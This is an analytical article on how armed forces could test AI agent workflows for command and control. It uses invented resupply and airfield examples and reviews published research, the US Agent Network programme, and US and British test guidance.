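# Testing AI agent workflows for military use: safety, trust and reliability

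## What an agent workflow is and how armed forces test systems

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it use tools, keep memory and act over several steps towards a goal. An agent workflow is a task that one or more agents carry out in steps, with each step using the output of the one before. Armed forces are buying these workflows for command and control, which is how commanders and their staffs direct forces. This work includes tracking the situation, drafting plans, and moving units and supplies. The US Department of War, for example, launched a programme called Agent Network in June 2026 and promised to test it rigorously. Most of the terms used in such testing are older than AI agents, and some don't fit them well.

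### A resupply plan, step by step

In an invented example, a staff officer in a brigade headquarters types a request on Monday evening for a plan to deliver fuel and water to three forward battalions by 0600 on Wednesday.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a generic set of parts for a system like this. The officer is the operator, who gives the task and approves or rejects the result. The orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents (subagents) and combines their results. The model, here a large language model, does the interpreting and reasoning. The tools are whatever the agents can call, such as a stock database, a route service or a messaging system. Memory holds the context of the current request and anything the system has kept from earlier ones. The paper presents this layout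 only as an illustration, and a real military system might be arranged differently.

One run could go like this:

1. The orchestrator splits the request into stocks, routes and drafting, and gives the stock question to a subagent.
2. The stock subagent queries the database. Depot A reported this afternoon and Depot B four days ago. The subagent writes a summary to the effect that both depots can cover the request, and leaves out the dates.
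3. The orchestrator passes that summary, in ordinary English, to the route subagent.
4. Depot B is closer, so the route subagent checks only the roads from Depot B. It finds a note in memory, left over from a plan two weeks earlier, about a closed bridge, and routes the convoy around it.
5. The drafting subagent writes a plan for twelve trucks leaving Depot B at 0130 on Wednesday.
6. The orchestrator sends the plan to the officer, who reads it and approves it.

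The trajectory of a run is the full record, in order, of the sources read, tools called, intermediate outputs and actions taken. Suppose that Depot B gave away most of its fuel on Sunday, and that engineers reopened the bridge last week. The plan would still read well, and a reader would have to go back to step 2 to find that the stock report was out of date.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) describe a similar hypothetical case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing. No single component appears to have failed.

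### The model, the agent and the deployed system

Testers can examine this workflow at three levels, which Richard and colleagues treat as nested.

At the model level, testers give the language model selected inputs and examine its outputs, for example to see whether it can add up the litres in a fixed stock report. Developers can't yet determine a model's behaviour from its internal mechanisms, so they rely mostly on such observations, which only ever cover a sample of its behaviour. At the agent level, testers add the surrounding software and check, for example, whether the stock subagent queries the right database and takes account of dates. At the level of the deployed system, the agents work with each other and with people inside an organisation. Testers then check whether the officer catches the old stock report at the end of a long shift and whether the fuel arrives.

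A good result at one level doesn't carry over to the next. A model that adds litres perfectly will add four-day-old litres perfectly.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) divides testing slightly differently. Its slides from early 2024, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, have separate frameworks for testing the model, its integration into a system, its performance on representative missions against realistic adversaries, and its effect on the people who use it. One lesson in the slides is that generative AI has made it even more important to evaluate the human and the AI as a unit. The office's shared software tools, however, covered only the model, and the first of them dealt with recognising objects in images.

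At any level, testers also need to specify the test article, which is the exact version of the system under test, including its model, prompts, tools, permissions and starting memory. Pan and colleagues want any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow documented and the affected parts retested, because evidence from the earlier configuration may no longer be valid. Memory complicates this because it can change the system without a software update. Once the resupply workflow has stored a note about a bridge, for example, it is no longer quite the workflow that the testers examined.

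### Developmental and operational testing

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes how the service has traditionally tested aircraft and other equipment. Developmental testing takes place while the equipment is being designed and built. Engineers test components, then subsystems, then the integrated system against the technical specification and the contract. Operational testing comes later and assesses whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system in conditions as close as possible to combat.

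Aircraft have gone through developmental testing and then operational testing, with no overlap between the two. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. A system that passes both can be fielded, though it may take several more years to reach its full capability.

In a developmental test of the resupply workflow, testers might give the stock subagent a few hundred reports, some out of date, and count how often it raises a warning. In an operational test, a brigade staff would use the whole workflow during a field exercise, with the network dropping out and another unit playing the enemy.

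The committee concluded that the designers of the two-phase sequence did not have AI in mind and that the sequence fails when testers apply it to AI. A deployed model is certain to meet conditions that were missing from its training data, so engineers have to keep retraining it and testers have to keep testing it after fielding. The committee's example was an image model that mislabels an unfamiliar object. A chain of agents is much more complex, so the sequence seems unlikely to work for the resupply workflow. The distinction between the two kinds of testing still seems worth keeping, because engineers looking for faults and a staff trying to complete a mission learn different things.

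Richard and colleagues separate three further roles that people tend to conflate in everyday speech. Testing produces data about how a system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation means judging that data against stated criteria. An authority, usually outside the test organisation, decides whether to field the system based on the evaluation, operational need, cost and schedule.

For example, suppose testers run the resupply workflow 200 times with an old stock report in the database, and it gives no warning in 14 of those runs. Evaluators then compare this 7% miss rate with a limit of 5% and conclude that the workflow falls short. A commander with too few logisticians may still decide to field it, on condition that an officer checks every date by hand. That could be sensible, but nobody should later report it as a passed test. One speaker told the National Academies committee that leaders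 will sometimes field a capability they don't fully trust because they find it so compelling.

### Safety, reliability and trust

Pan and colleagues call a system reliable if it can be depended on to do its intended job for a given length of time under given conditions, and if clear evidence supports this. A claim that the resupply workflow is "95% reliable" is meaningless unless failure is defined and the conditions are stated.

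*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The study evaluated 15 models on two civilian benchmarks. It measured whether agents behave the same way across runs, whether they still perform well when conditions change, whether their stated confidence matches their results, and how much harm they do when they break rules.

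The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adopts a definition of AI safety as avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data and conditions of use. For a military workflow, Richard and colleagues define safety more narrowly as avoiding behaviour with consequences outside the agreed envelope, meaning the declared limits of the system's use. The engineering association IEEE distinguishes reliability, which is about whether the system performs its intended function, from safety, which is about whether it causes unintended harm.

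Safety and reliability overlap. Pan and colleagues count unauthorised actions and privacy breaches as failures, so their idea of reliability includes much of safety. Rabanser and colleagues make safety one of four dimensions of reliability but leave it out of their overall score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average, so they treat safety as a separate hard limit. This is a good practical reason for a test team to keep the two terms distinct and record separate results for each.

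A version of the resupply workflow might, in every run, produce a workable plan on time but also book fuel stops through a commercial website where an enemy could read the convoy's timetable. If the requirement mentions only the plan, this workflow is reliable, even though it is unsafe every time. Another version might be safe, keeping every plan within its limits and getting the stocks right, while the officers wrongly distrust it and redo all its work by hand because an earlier product once stranded a convoy.

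The word "trust" causes confusion because people use it for at least two things. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, a guide for defence testers, locate trustworthiness in the system and trust in the mind of the person. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, argues that it is a mistake to speak of trust as one thing. An authority that has to permit the use of a system needs justified confidence, i.e. confidence that the evidence supports. An operator has a personal willingness to rely on the system, which also depends on the interface, training and familiarity. More testing helps with justified confidence, but it doesn't necessarily change how operators use the system. For operators, the aim is calibrated reliance, which means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

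Both kinds of trust should match the system's trustworthiness, for which Tate gives three conditions: when people use the system correctly, it dependably does its job well; it dependably does nothing undesirable; and the people it is meant to work with will dependably use it correctly. The last condition is easy to forget. Tate mentions AI systems for reading medical images that improved doctors' detection of cancer in controlled experiments but raised costs in ordinary clinics without improving it.

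In the 2003 Iraq war, the Patriot air and missile defence system was reliable against missiles but unsafe for friendly aircraft. It intercepted all nine ballistic missiles that it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three friendly aircrew. According to Razin and Alexander, the operators had the time and the means to stop both engagements, but their training had taught them to trust the system when they should have questioned it. Testing had involved a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of live passes and hundreds of simulated flight paths. The war involved tens of thousands of friendly sorties, many with features that the tests had lacked. Patriot was not an AI agent, and Razin and Alexander stress that many causes contributed to the shootdowns. But its perfect record against missiles was very weak evidence of safety around friendly aircraft, and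 it increased the operators' misplaced trust.

### Assurance cases and oracles

An assurance case is a structured set of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that links the two. For the resupply workflow, a claim might be that during exercises in the brigade's own area it warns of stock reports older than a day at least 95 times in 100. The evidence might be 200 new runs, after a repair, with one miss. The argument has to explain why the results of those runs should hold in the exercise, because they used the same model and tools, similar reports, and a memory as full as it will be in use. Richard and colleagues worry most about cases in which claims and evidence are both present but nobody has examined the argument. They think agentic systems cause trouble at this step because behaviour under test no longer matches behaviour in the field in the ways that established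 methods assume. Their conclusion rests on a review of 240 published testing practices and about a dozen interviews, with no experiments, and classified programmes may already have dealt with some of the gaps.

To count misses, testers also need an oracle, which is a standard or procedure for deciding whether observed behaviour was correct. A calculator is enough to check a sum of litres. A choice between two passable roads may have no single right answer, so the oracle might be a rule about bridge loads or a panel of experienced logisticians. Monday's run would have passed if the oracle had covered only the finished plan.

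### Inputs that the tester does not supply

In ordinary testing, the tester can choose the system's inputs in advance and so can link its outputs to known causes. In the resupply workflow, the tester writes the officer's request and can fix which tools are available, but the other inputs arise during the run. The route subagent works from whatever summary the stock subagent writes, and the route may change if that summary mentions Depot A first or includes the dates.

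Testing the route subagent alone, with tidy summaries from the test team, may therefore create conditions that never occur in the full chain. Testing the whole chain can make it hard to identify why the plans got worse. Suppose testers compare storm runs with clear ones to see whether bad weather worsens the plans. In a storm, the workflow may consult other sources, perhaps more road reports and fewer stock reports. The weather has then changed both the difficulty of the task and the information that went into it. If the storm plans are worse, testers can't tell from the plans alone which change was responsible.

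## Agent Network: what a promise of rigorous testing would have to show

The US Department of War announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026 in a press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The programme's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department plans to use them in battle management, decision support and targeting. According to Perez, a reporter at the trade outlet MeriTalk, the first uses will be in military decision-making and predictive targeting, and units will get agents from a common network instead of each building its own tools.

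The CDAO leads the programme with the Pacific, Southern and European regional commands. In May, the office's head, Cameron Stanley, had already described the Pacific command as a co-lead in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House subcommittee. Two companies supply the main technology. Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, the department's principal command-and-control software, and Lumbra makes software that orchestrates agents.

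The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Even if this is accurate, testers still have a lot to examine, because commanders can't choose an option they aren't shown. Richard and colleagues argue that an agent takes on part of the decision when it chooses which sources to query, since that choice determines what information the command can use.

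In the release, the department also promises that Agent Network will undergo "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, so that it improves mission performance and respects US legal and ethical obligations. Because the promise covers fielding, it commits the department to keep testing after the system enters service.

### What is public about the testing

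The department did not say in the release who would do the testing, what they would measure or what would count as failure. Stanley's testimony six weeks earlier contained no test plan or results for the programme either. In April his deputy for intelligence, Robert Malpass, praised a test team working on "how to evaluate the safety, the trust, the reliability" of workflows that use AI, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026), a trade overview. His wording suggests the team was still developing its methods.

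The figures officials do give mostly concern speed and scale. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, and had cut targeting timelines from days to seconds. He treated it as settled that such systems work and focused on how to extend them to three million users. These figures concern Maven, not Agent Network, and don't show how often the software was wrong.

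Agent Network is one of seven priority projects in the department's AI strategy. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered "deployment velocity" metrics for all seven, with reports at least monthly, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A project could score well on such a metric by deploying its system quickly, even if the system gave bad advice half the time.

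In its strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) also told the leaders of the seven projects to demonstrate progress to two senior officials every month and to arrange a first demonstration by users within six months. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), dates the memo to 9 January, so the deadline for the first demonstration was 9 July. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, wrote on 18 August that the department had missed it and had made no statement about the status of the projects.

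They may be right about Agent Network, but that is hard to check. The memo passage that sets the deadline doesn't call for a public demonstration, so one could have taken place in private. Their claim also seems too sweeping when applied to all seven projects. The Potomac Officers Club describes a live drone demonstration in January under a different project and another that the department planned for June.

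In November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, with existing programmes to continue without interruption (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). On 24 November, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the office had removed details of its priorities and structure from its website, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven. As of early December 2026, no test plan, test result or demonstration of Agent Network appears to be public.

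The department may well be testing Agent Network in secret. It has good reason not to publish detailed results, because an enemy would search them for the conditions in which the agents fail. But outsiders can't tell whether secret testing is happening or there is no testing at all. The department could probably reveal three things without helping an enemy much: who does the testing, what kinds of claim they test and how long a result stays valid.

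In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence intelligence security official outside the programme acknowledged that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge. The official was describing the many offices that are starting to deploy agents and let staff build their own. Stanley had counted more than 60,000 agents on the department's general AI platform by May. A small set of controlled agents for commanders would be easier to track, so the remark applies only indirectly to Agent Network.

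### A broad claim and a narrow one

To turn the department's promise into an assurance case, someone has to write down the claims that the testing should support. The obvious claim, "Agent Network is reliable", is hard to test because it doesn't define failure or the conditions of use.

A narrower claim is easier to test. In an invented example, a regional headquarters uses an agent workflow to keep track of 40 airfields, and the claim reads as follows:

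> The workflow advises the night watch on whether each of 40 listed airfields is open, using six named report feeds. With network delays of up to ten minutes and no deliberate deception, it warns the officer in at least 95 of every 100 cases in which the feeds disagree. This claim expires after 90 days, or as soon as anyone changes the model, the tools or the feeds.

The role is advice to one watch team on one subject. The claim does not cover another team that uses the workflow to propose targets. The conditions cover the feeds, the delays and the absence of deception. The measure is a count that two testers should be able to agree on. Any run in which the feeds conflict and no warning appears is a miss, whatever the reason. The expiry date prevents an officer from relying on this winter's test next summer.

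The claim also explicitly excludes deception, which an enemy will certainly try. An authority that reads it therefore knows that it needs a separate claim about deception or some other safeguard, such as a second source that the agents can't alter. Readers of the broad claim can't see that it has the same gap.

Richard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their review. They think published testing methods can't support broad claims about how a whole agentic system behaves, but could support narrow ones, provided some methods mature and testers declare what remains uncertain. Where testers can't produce evidence, the remaining uncertainty should have an expiry condition and a named owner.

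Both requirements look difficult for Agent Network. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department's strategy requires it to adopt frontier AI models within 30 days of their release. If Agent Network follows that rule, a new model could end the airfield claim long before its 90 days are up, and testers would have to repeat their work as often as AI companies release new models. Kane and Chaudhry add that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars but didn't say which office was responsible for it or provide money. The public also can't learn who runs the main software platform, which makes it hard to assign uncertainty to an owner.

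### From the test to the field

Suppose the airfield testers write 400 sets of reports in which the feeds disagree, and the workflow warns in 388 of them, or 97%, which is above the 95% in the claim. The assurance case still needs an argument that results from 400 runs in a test facility will hold on the night watch.

According to Richard and colleagues, evidence comes from a particular version of a system, observed at sampled points under particular conditions and with particular measures. It supports a claim about the system in service only as far as each of these matches reality.

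Each can fail to match in the airfield example. The tests began with an empty memory, but after six weeks in service the memory holds hundreds of notes about which feeds were wrong before, and the agent has stopped consulting one feed. The testers gave the agent both of the conflicting reports, but on the night watch it picks its own feeds and may never open the one with the conflicting report. The testers chose 400 sets of reports as typical, but slightly different wording might have led the agent to take different steps, so it's unclear how many other cases each set represents. They also counted warnings on the screen, some of which may have appeared only because the agent misread a date.

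The fault is in the argument that connects the count of warnings to the claim. Richard and colleagues call the argument the weak link. An auditor would find nothing wrong with the claim or the count themselves.

With older equipment, this step is often short. If a field radio works at −30°C and at 50°C in a test chamber, engineers have good physical reasons to expect it to work at 20°C in a truck, and the signals it receives don't change its circuits. Testers may never need to write the argument down for such equipment, but they do need to for an agent workflow.

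### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Richard and colleagues examined what established tests assume about the system under test. They screened 26 documents, mainly from US, British and NATO military organisations, and extracted 240 testing practices. They included a practice if the document made clear what testers examine, at what stage of the system's life, and against what criterion. For each practice, they recorded only the assumptions that the description stated or directly implied.

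They compared these assumptions with seven properties of agents, such as persistent memory and delegation to subagents. In July and August 2026 they also held about a dozen interviews, each 30 to 60 minutes long, with people who work in military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy. They used the interviews to interpret and qualify what they had read. They arrived at eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them.

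| Assumption | What testers take for granted | Agent property that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and let one example stand for each class | The agent can devise new actions while pursuing a goal |
| Specifiable inputs | They can specify the inputs when they design the test | The agent decides which sources to query, and the set of available sources can grow |
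| Fixed connections | They know before deployment which platforms, services and tools the system will use | New tools and subagents can join after certification |
| Repeatable behaviour | Repeated trials under the same conditions are independent samples of one stable process | Each step affects the next, so variation builds up during a run, and memory can carry over between runs |
| Evidence that stays current | Results remain valid until somebody declares a change to the system | Memory and connections can change without a declared change |
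| Stable objectives | The goal stays as it was when they designed the test | The agent can reorder its priorities as the situation changes |
| Parts that predict the whole | A component's test results are a good guide to its behaviour inside the full system | Agents delegate in ordinary language, and one agent's output becomes another's input |
| Effective human supervision | An operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to stop it | Memory, shifting priorities, open-ended actions, run-to-run variation and delegation all make the system harder to follow |

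Some of these difficulties predate agents. Language models could give different answers to the same question before they were given tools, and changing conditions can make test results out of date for any deployed machine-learning system. Human supervision had already failed with Patriot, which had no AI agents. Richard and colleagues acknowledge much of this, but argue that agents strain the eight assumptions together, so the argument that rests on them is hard to repair by fixing just one.

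The last row matters most for the department's promise, because the assurance that commanders remain in charge of every decision depends on effective supervision. Richard and colleagues propose ten testable claims for the first seven assumptions, but they mostly leave supervision aside because it needs experiments with human subjects, which their review didn't cover. They also point out that testers must measure how a system normally behaves before they can judge whether an operator relies on it appropriately. They conclude that until there are criteria for adequate awareness, time and workload, a commitment to human oversight rests on an operator being present, without evidence that the operator is exercising oversight.

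Approval records wouldn't fill this gap, because a 99% approval rate could mean that the options are excellent or that officers have stopped reading them. Richard and colleagues want test teams to record rejections and the reasons for them. In the airfield example, a narrow, testable claim about oversight could be that officers with two minutes to decide reject a planted wrong report at least nine times out of ten, though that rate might not be good enough for a decision about a strike.

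### How far the study can be trusted

The study's most serious weakness is that it doesn't measure anything. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly infer the strain from the properties of agents and the descriptions of test methods. In their comparison, they recorded how a property of agents violates each assumption. Researchers who look for violations this way will probably find some, so it isn't very surprising that all eight assumptions came out weakened. Their account of the method doesn't mention a second reader who independently checked which assumptions the documents implied.

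Every test relies on assumptions that are slightly false, so it matters how much they distort the result. If six weeks of memory lowered the airfield workflow's warning rate from 97% to 96.5%, the assumption that evidence stays current would be false, but the commander would have no reason to care. If it lowered the rate to 70%, relying on the test result would be dangerous. We can't tell from the study which of these is the case.

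Richard and colleagues answer that they are identifying where evidence is thin, not judging any particular fielded system. They cite civilian experiments for several of the mechanisms but warn that nobody has tested those findings under command-and-control conditions. This is a fair answer, but it limits the table's use. A test team can use it as a good list of things to measure, but not to estimate how badly Agent Network would do.

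A second objection is that the study covers only public practice, so classified programmes may have closed some of the gaps. Official documents also describe formal procedures better than what experienced testers do day to day. Richard and colleagues raise both points. They mention practices that may already meet some of the requirements, such as software pipelines that test each change automatically, security approvals that officials review continuously, and the practical knowledge of people who run test ranges. They want readers to treat the gaps as gaps in what has been documented.

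The interviews could only partly correct for this, because there were few of them and the researchers found the participants through personal relationships. So the study doesn't show that the department tests Agent Network badly. But it does give members of Congress and allied governments a reason to ask for the argument as well as the test results, and security rules could allow some of them to see it even if the public can't.

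Experienced testers may also object that none of this is new, and that agents are one more system with too many possible behaviours to test them all. No one has ever tested an aircraft at every combination of speed, height, load and weather. Testers sample these conditions, and they have long known that testing can reveal faults but can't prove that none remain.

Richard and colleagues reply that established methods never required a complete list of behaviours, only some structure that lets a sample represent the rest. With an aircraft, two test points at similar speeds and heights usually give similar results, so testers can concentrate on the edges of the permitted range. With an agent workflow, two almost identical requests may lead to different sources, tools and subagents, so testers have much less reason to believe that a sample represents the workflow's other behaviour.

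This reply seems right for a workflow that can do almost anything with almost any source, but it's weaker for a tightly restricted one. If the airfield workflow can open only six feeds and can report only "open", "closed" or "reports disagree", its behaviour again has a good deal of structure, and ordinary sampling should work reasonably well. A narrow claim therefore helps with testing only if something keeps the system within the limits the claim describes.

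Agent Network, by contrast, is meant to make agents widely available through a common network. In another invented example, if its three commands each used the agents in five roles, with one set of sources for peacetime and another for war, there would be 30 combinations. If each combination needed its own claim and each claim expired after 90 days, the test team would face about 120 rounds of testing a year, not counting those for new models. The team could save work by using evidence from one command to support a claim about another, but each time it would have to explain why the evidence carried over, for example why results from Europe should hold in the Pacific.

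## US and British test guidance applied to an agent workflow

A team testing the resupply workflow would have plenty of official guidance to read. Since December 2024 the US department has published a manual on operational testing of AI and two guidebooks on developmental testing, all under its older name, the Department of Defense. Britain's Ministry of Defence has a directive on dependable AI. But none of the three American documents fully covers a planning workflow built on a large language model, and the reason is different for each.

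### Binding rules and advice

According to a webinar by CSIAC (2025), an information centre for defence engineers, American instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it.

The binding document is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the department buys by any route, including through secret programmes. It implements a new instruction on operational testing, which overrides any conflicting rules in an older one, according to the *DOT&E OT&E/LFT&E Instruction Overview* (2024), a notice from the department's acquisition university (DAU).

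The manual is most specific about data. Developers train a model on one dataset, tune it on a second, and share a third with the testers so that both sides measure the model in the same way. The testers keep a fourth to themselves. It shares no examples with the others and must reflect real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include cases unlike those in training. This makes it harder for a developer to build a system that does well only on the test.

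Testers then have to evaluate the model inside the full system, together with any other models and the people who use it. They measure how often the system does its assigned tasks correctly, how often it does things nobody intended, and whether users can predict its actions and react when it surprises them. The programme manager has to state in advance what will trigger new testing after fielding. These requirements would suit the resupply workflow well.

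However, paragraph 1.1.b excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning and other advanced types until test procedures for them "mature". The manual isn't entirely consistent about this, because its section on test plans lists hallucinations, a fault of generative AI, among the things that could push a system outside its expected limits. The glossary defines them as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. Still, the exclusion is explicit, so the workflow's language model seems to fall outside the manual. If the route service used an ordinary supervised model to predict driving times, the manual would cover that model.

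The manual has no end date, but the department keeps adding to its test rules. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reported one addition in March. A test team should check the current text of paragraph 1.1.b before assuming the exclusion still applies.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is advisory, starts from the premise that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are unpredictable, they are sensitive to small changes in input, and some are too complex and opaque to inspect. Developers also change the configuration so quickly that results from one test are hard to generalise. The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development and checking that each requirement can be tested. It also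 recommends formal methods, which can prove mathematically that a component obeys a stated rule. Such a proof might work for the code that stops the resupply workflow from sending a message without approval. It is much less likely to work for the language model, since nobody can define a good summary mathematically. The department left the problems of testing generative AI to later releases of this guidebook too.

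The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is also advice. It covers systems that act independently and physically in the world, and explicitly excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", such as a workflow that drafts a convoy plan for an officer. If the same workflow could dispatch driverless trucks, the guidebook would presumably apply. Several of its methods suit agents well, and test teams can use them even for workflows outside its scope. These methods include assurance cases, adversarial testing, runtime assurance (a separate component that monitors the system and intervenes if the system breaks a limit) and cognitive instrumentation, which means recording how the system reached a decision as well as what it did.

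The CDAO's four frameworks of April 2024, which range from the model to the people who use it, are also advisory. The manual gives the CDAO the job of issuing guidance and best practices, while the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves any departures from the manual by programmes on a special oversight list. The frameworks may be the easiest of the American documents to apply to the workflow, because the CDAO already took generative AI into account.

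Britain's main document is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, from November 2024. Its first part is a directive, so it binds Ministry of Defence staff. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) still cites it as policy. JSP 936 requires teams to assess the ethical risk of an AI project, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. A British brigade could use it to work out who has to accept the risk of the resupply workflow, but the brigade would still have to design tests to measure that risk.

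### The resupply workflow at each stage

An American test team could still follow the documents despite their exclusions. In the table below, the advice in the first row comes from the Department of Defense guidebook on AI, and the rest is from the department's manual. The last column lists questions about the workflow that this guidance would leave to the testers.

| Stage | What testers should do | What they would still have to settle |
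|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Join early and check that a workable test exists for each requirement | Which tools the agents may call, and which actions they may never take |
| Contract | Secure access to the training data, the trained model and the developer's records of each version | What to do if the supplier of a commercial model refuses |
| Model test | Hold back an independent dataset that includes errors and unfamiliar cases | How to hold back inputs that the agents write or find during a run |
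| Integration test | Assess each model and their combined results, and record unexpected behaviour | Whether to record and check every message that one subagent passes to another |
| Operational test | Use realistic conditions, including poisoned data, and measure how users cope with surprises | How full the memory should be at the start, and how to score a good plan based on the wrong sources |
| After fielding | Monitor the system, detect changes in its data and be able to return to an earlier version | Whether a new note in memory counts as a change, and how much to retest when a supplier replaces the model |

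The contract row may cause trouble first, because a company that sells access to a frontier model has strong commercial reasons to keep its training data and parameters secret. US agencies have already struggled with simpler rights. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* describes a case in which emergency officials couldn't share a model's outputs with their partners because their agency hadn't obtained the rights when it awarded the contract.

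Holding back test data is also harder with agents. The testers could keep 300 stock reports secret to test the stock subagent, much as the manual intends. They can't do the same for the route subagent, because it works from another agent's summary. It might be better to hold back whole starting situations, each with its own depots, roads, network faults and memory. But the workflow may store notes on a situation during the first run, and unless the testers wipe them, a second run no longer tests it on unseen material.

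Memory also complicates the last row. Suppose a new model performs badly and the brigade goes back to last month's version, as the manual envisages. The memory still holds four weeks of notes that the bad model wrote. The brigade is then using the old model with the newer memory, a combination nobody has tested, unless it also restores the old memory and loses anything useful added since.

The manual's guidance on model replacement seems to be written for programmes that control the training. It requires test plans to specify when, how and how often developers train the models. This is sensible for an image recogniser built under contract, but a brigade that rents a commercial model has no such schedule and may learn of a new version only when the supplier releases it. The manual also requires a plan for deciding when a change needs more testing, but the team has to work out for itself when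 that is.

### The 30-day target and the power to waive tests

The AI Acceleration Strategy, which Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026, leaves less time for this work. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes the 30-day target as an order to deploy the latest frontier models within 30 days of their public release. Holland & Knight gives a softer and probably more exact account, in which the CDAO must arrange a delivery schedule with suppliers that "enables" deployment within 30 days. On that reading, the department must be able to switch models within a month, but a commander could still wait for test results.

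Under the strategy, the Department of War also gave its components 30 days to hand over catalogues of their data and system interfaces at every level of classification. If agents can find more databases, testers will find it harder to list the inputs those agents might use. But the strategy also directs the department to use metrics to assess how new AI capabilities affect missions, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Measuring that effect properly would take something close to an operational test.

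Hegseth also named test and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks". Air University reported that he set up a "barrier removal SWAT team" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The manual's detailed rules on held-back data and monitoring are department policy, so the team could probably waive many of them. It couldn't waive the laws behind the manual, including the one requiring operational testing of major weapons programmes before full production, but that law may not cover a small software project.

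The team sits in the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, which also publishes both guidebooks and, according to GAO, has overseen the CDAO since August 2025. One official is therefore in charge of people who advise on testing, people who deploy AI and people who can remove requirements that slow deployment. These groups may well restrain each other in practice, but that depends on the official wanting them to.

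Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that military AI is a race. In a January speech quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), he complained of approvals that take months or years and argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

There are good reasons for this view. A delay leaves units with the old method, in which a tired officer with a spreadsheet can also overlook four-day-old stock reports. A newer model may fix faults that testers have already found in the current one. Some test rules also suit older machines better. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended broader test safety policies for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, partly because they pose a different risk to human lives than traditional crewed systems do.

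The argument is weakest, though, when the department is replacing a model that already works, which is where the 30-day target applies most directly. Suppose the brigade has a version of the workflow that warns of old stock reports 97 times in 100, and a new model scores better on public benchmarks. If testing takes six weeks, the brigade uses a version it knows for six more weeks. Nobody can tell what harm switching at once would do, and Rabanser and colleagues found that gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. If the brigade had no working version and was running out of fuel under attack, using a partly tested workflow could be the right choice.

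Some people deny that there is a trade-off. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. The department's policy presents responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, since people adopt what they trust. This is probably true over several years, because soldiers stop using unreliable tools. It is less convincing over one month, because a six-week test would not be finished by then.

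A month is enough for some kinds of testing. The manual requires testers to automate as much as they can, and a few thousand automated runs of the resupply workflow might take only days. A field exercise with a real planning staff takes much longer to arrange. Tests with human operators are therefore likely to be dropped first to meet the target, although the department needs them to support its promise that commanders remain in charge.

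### The people who oversee testing

CDAO officials told GAO that the office's Responsible AI Division is responsible for building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. The department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and GAO found that only three of the division's ten authorised posts were filled that month. Military Times reported that officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. The working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and during that time four parts of the department ran into problems that joint discussion could have eased.

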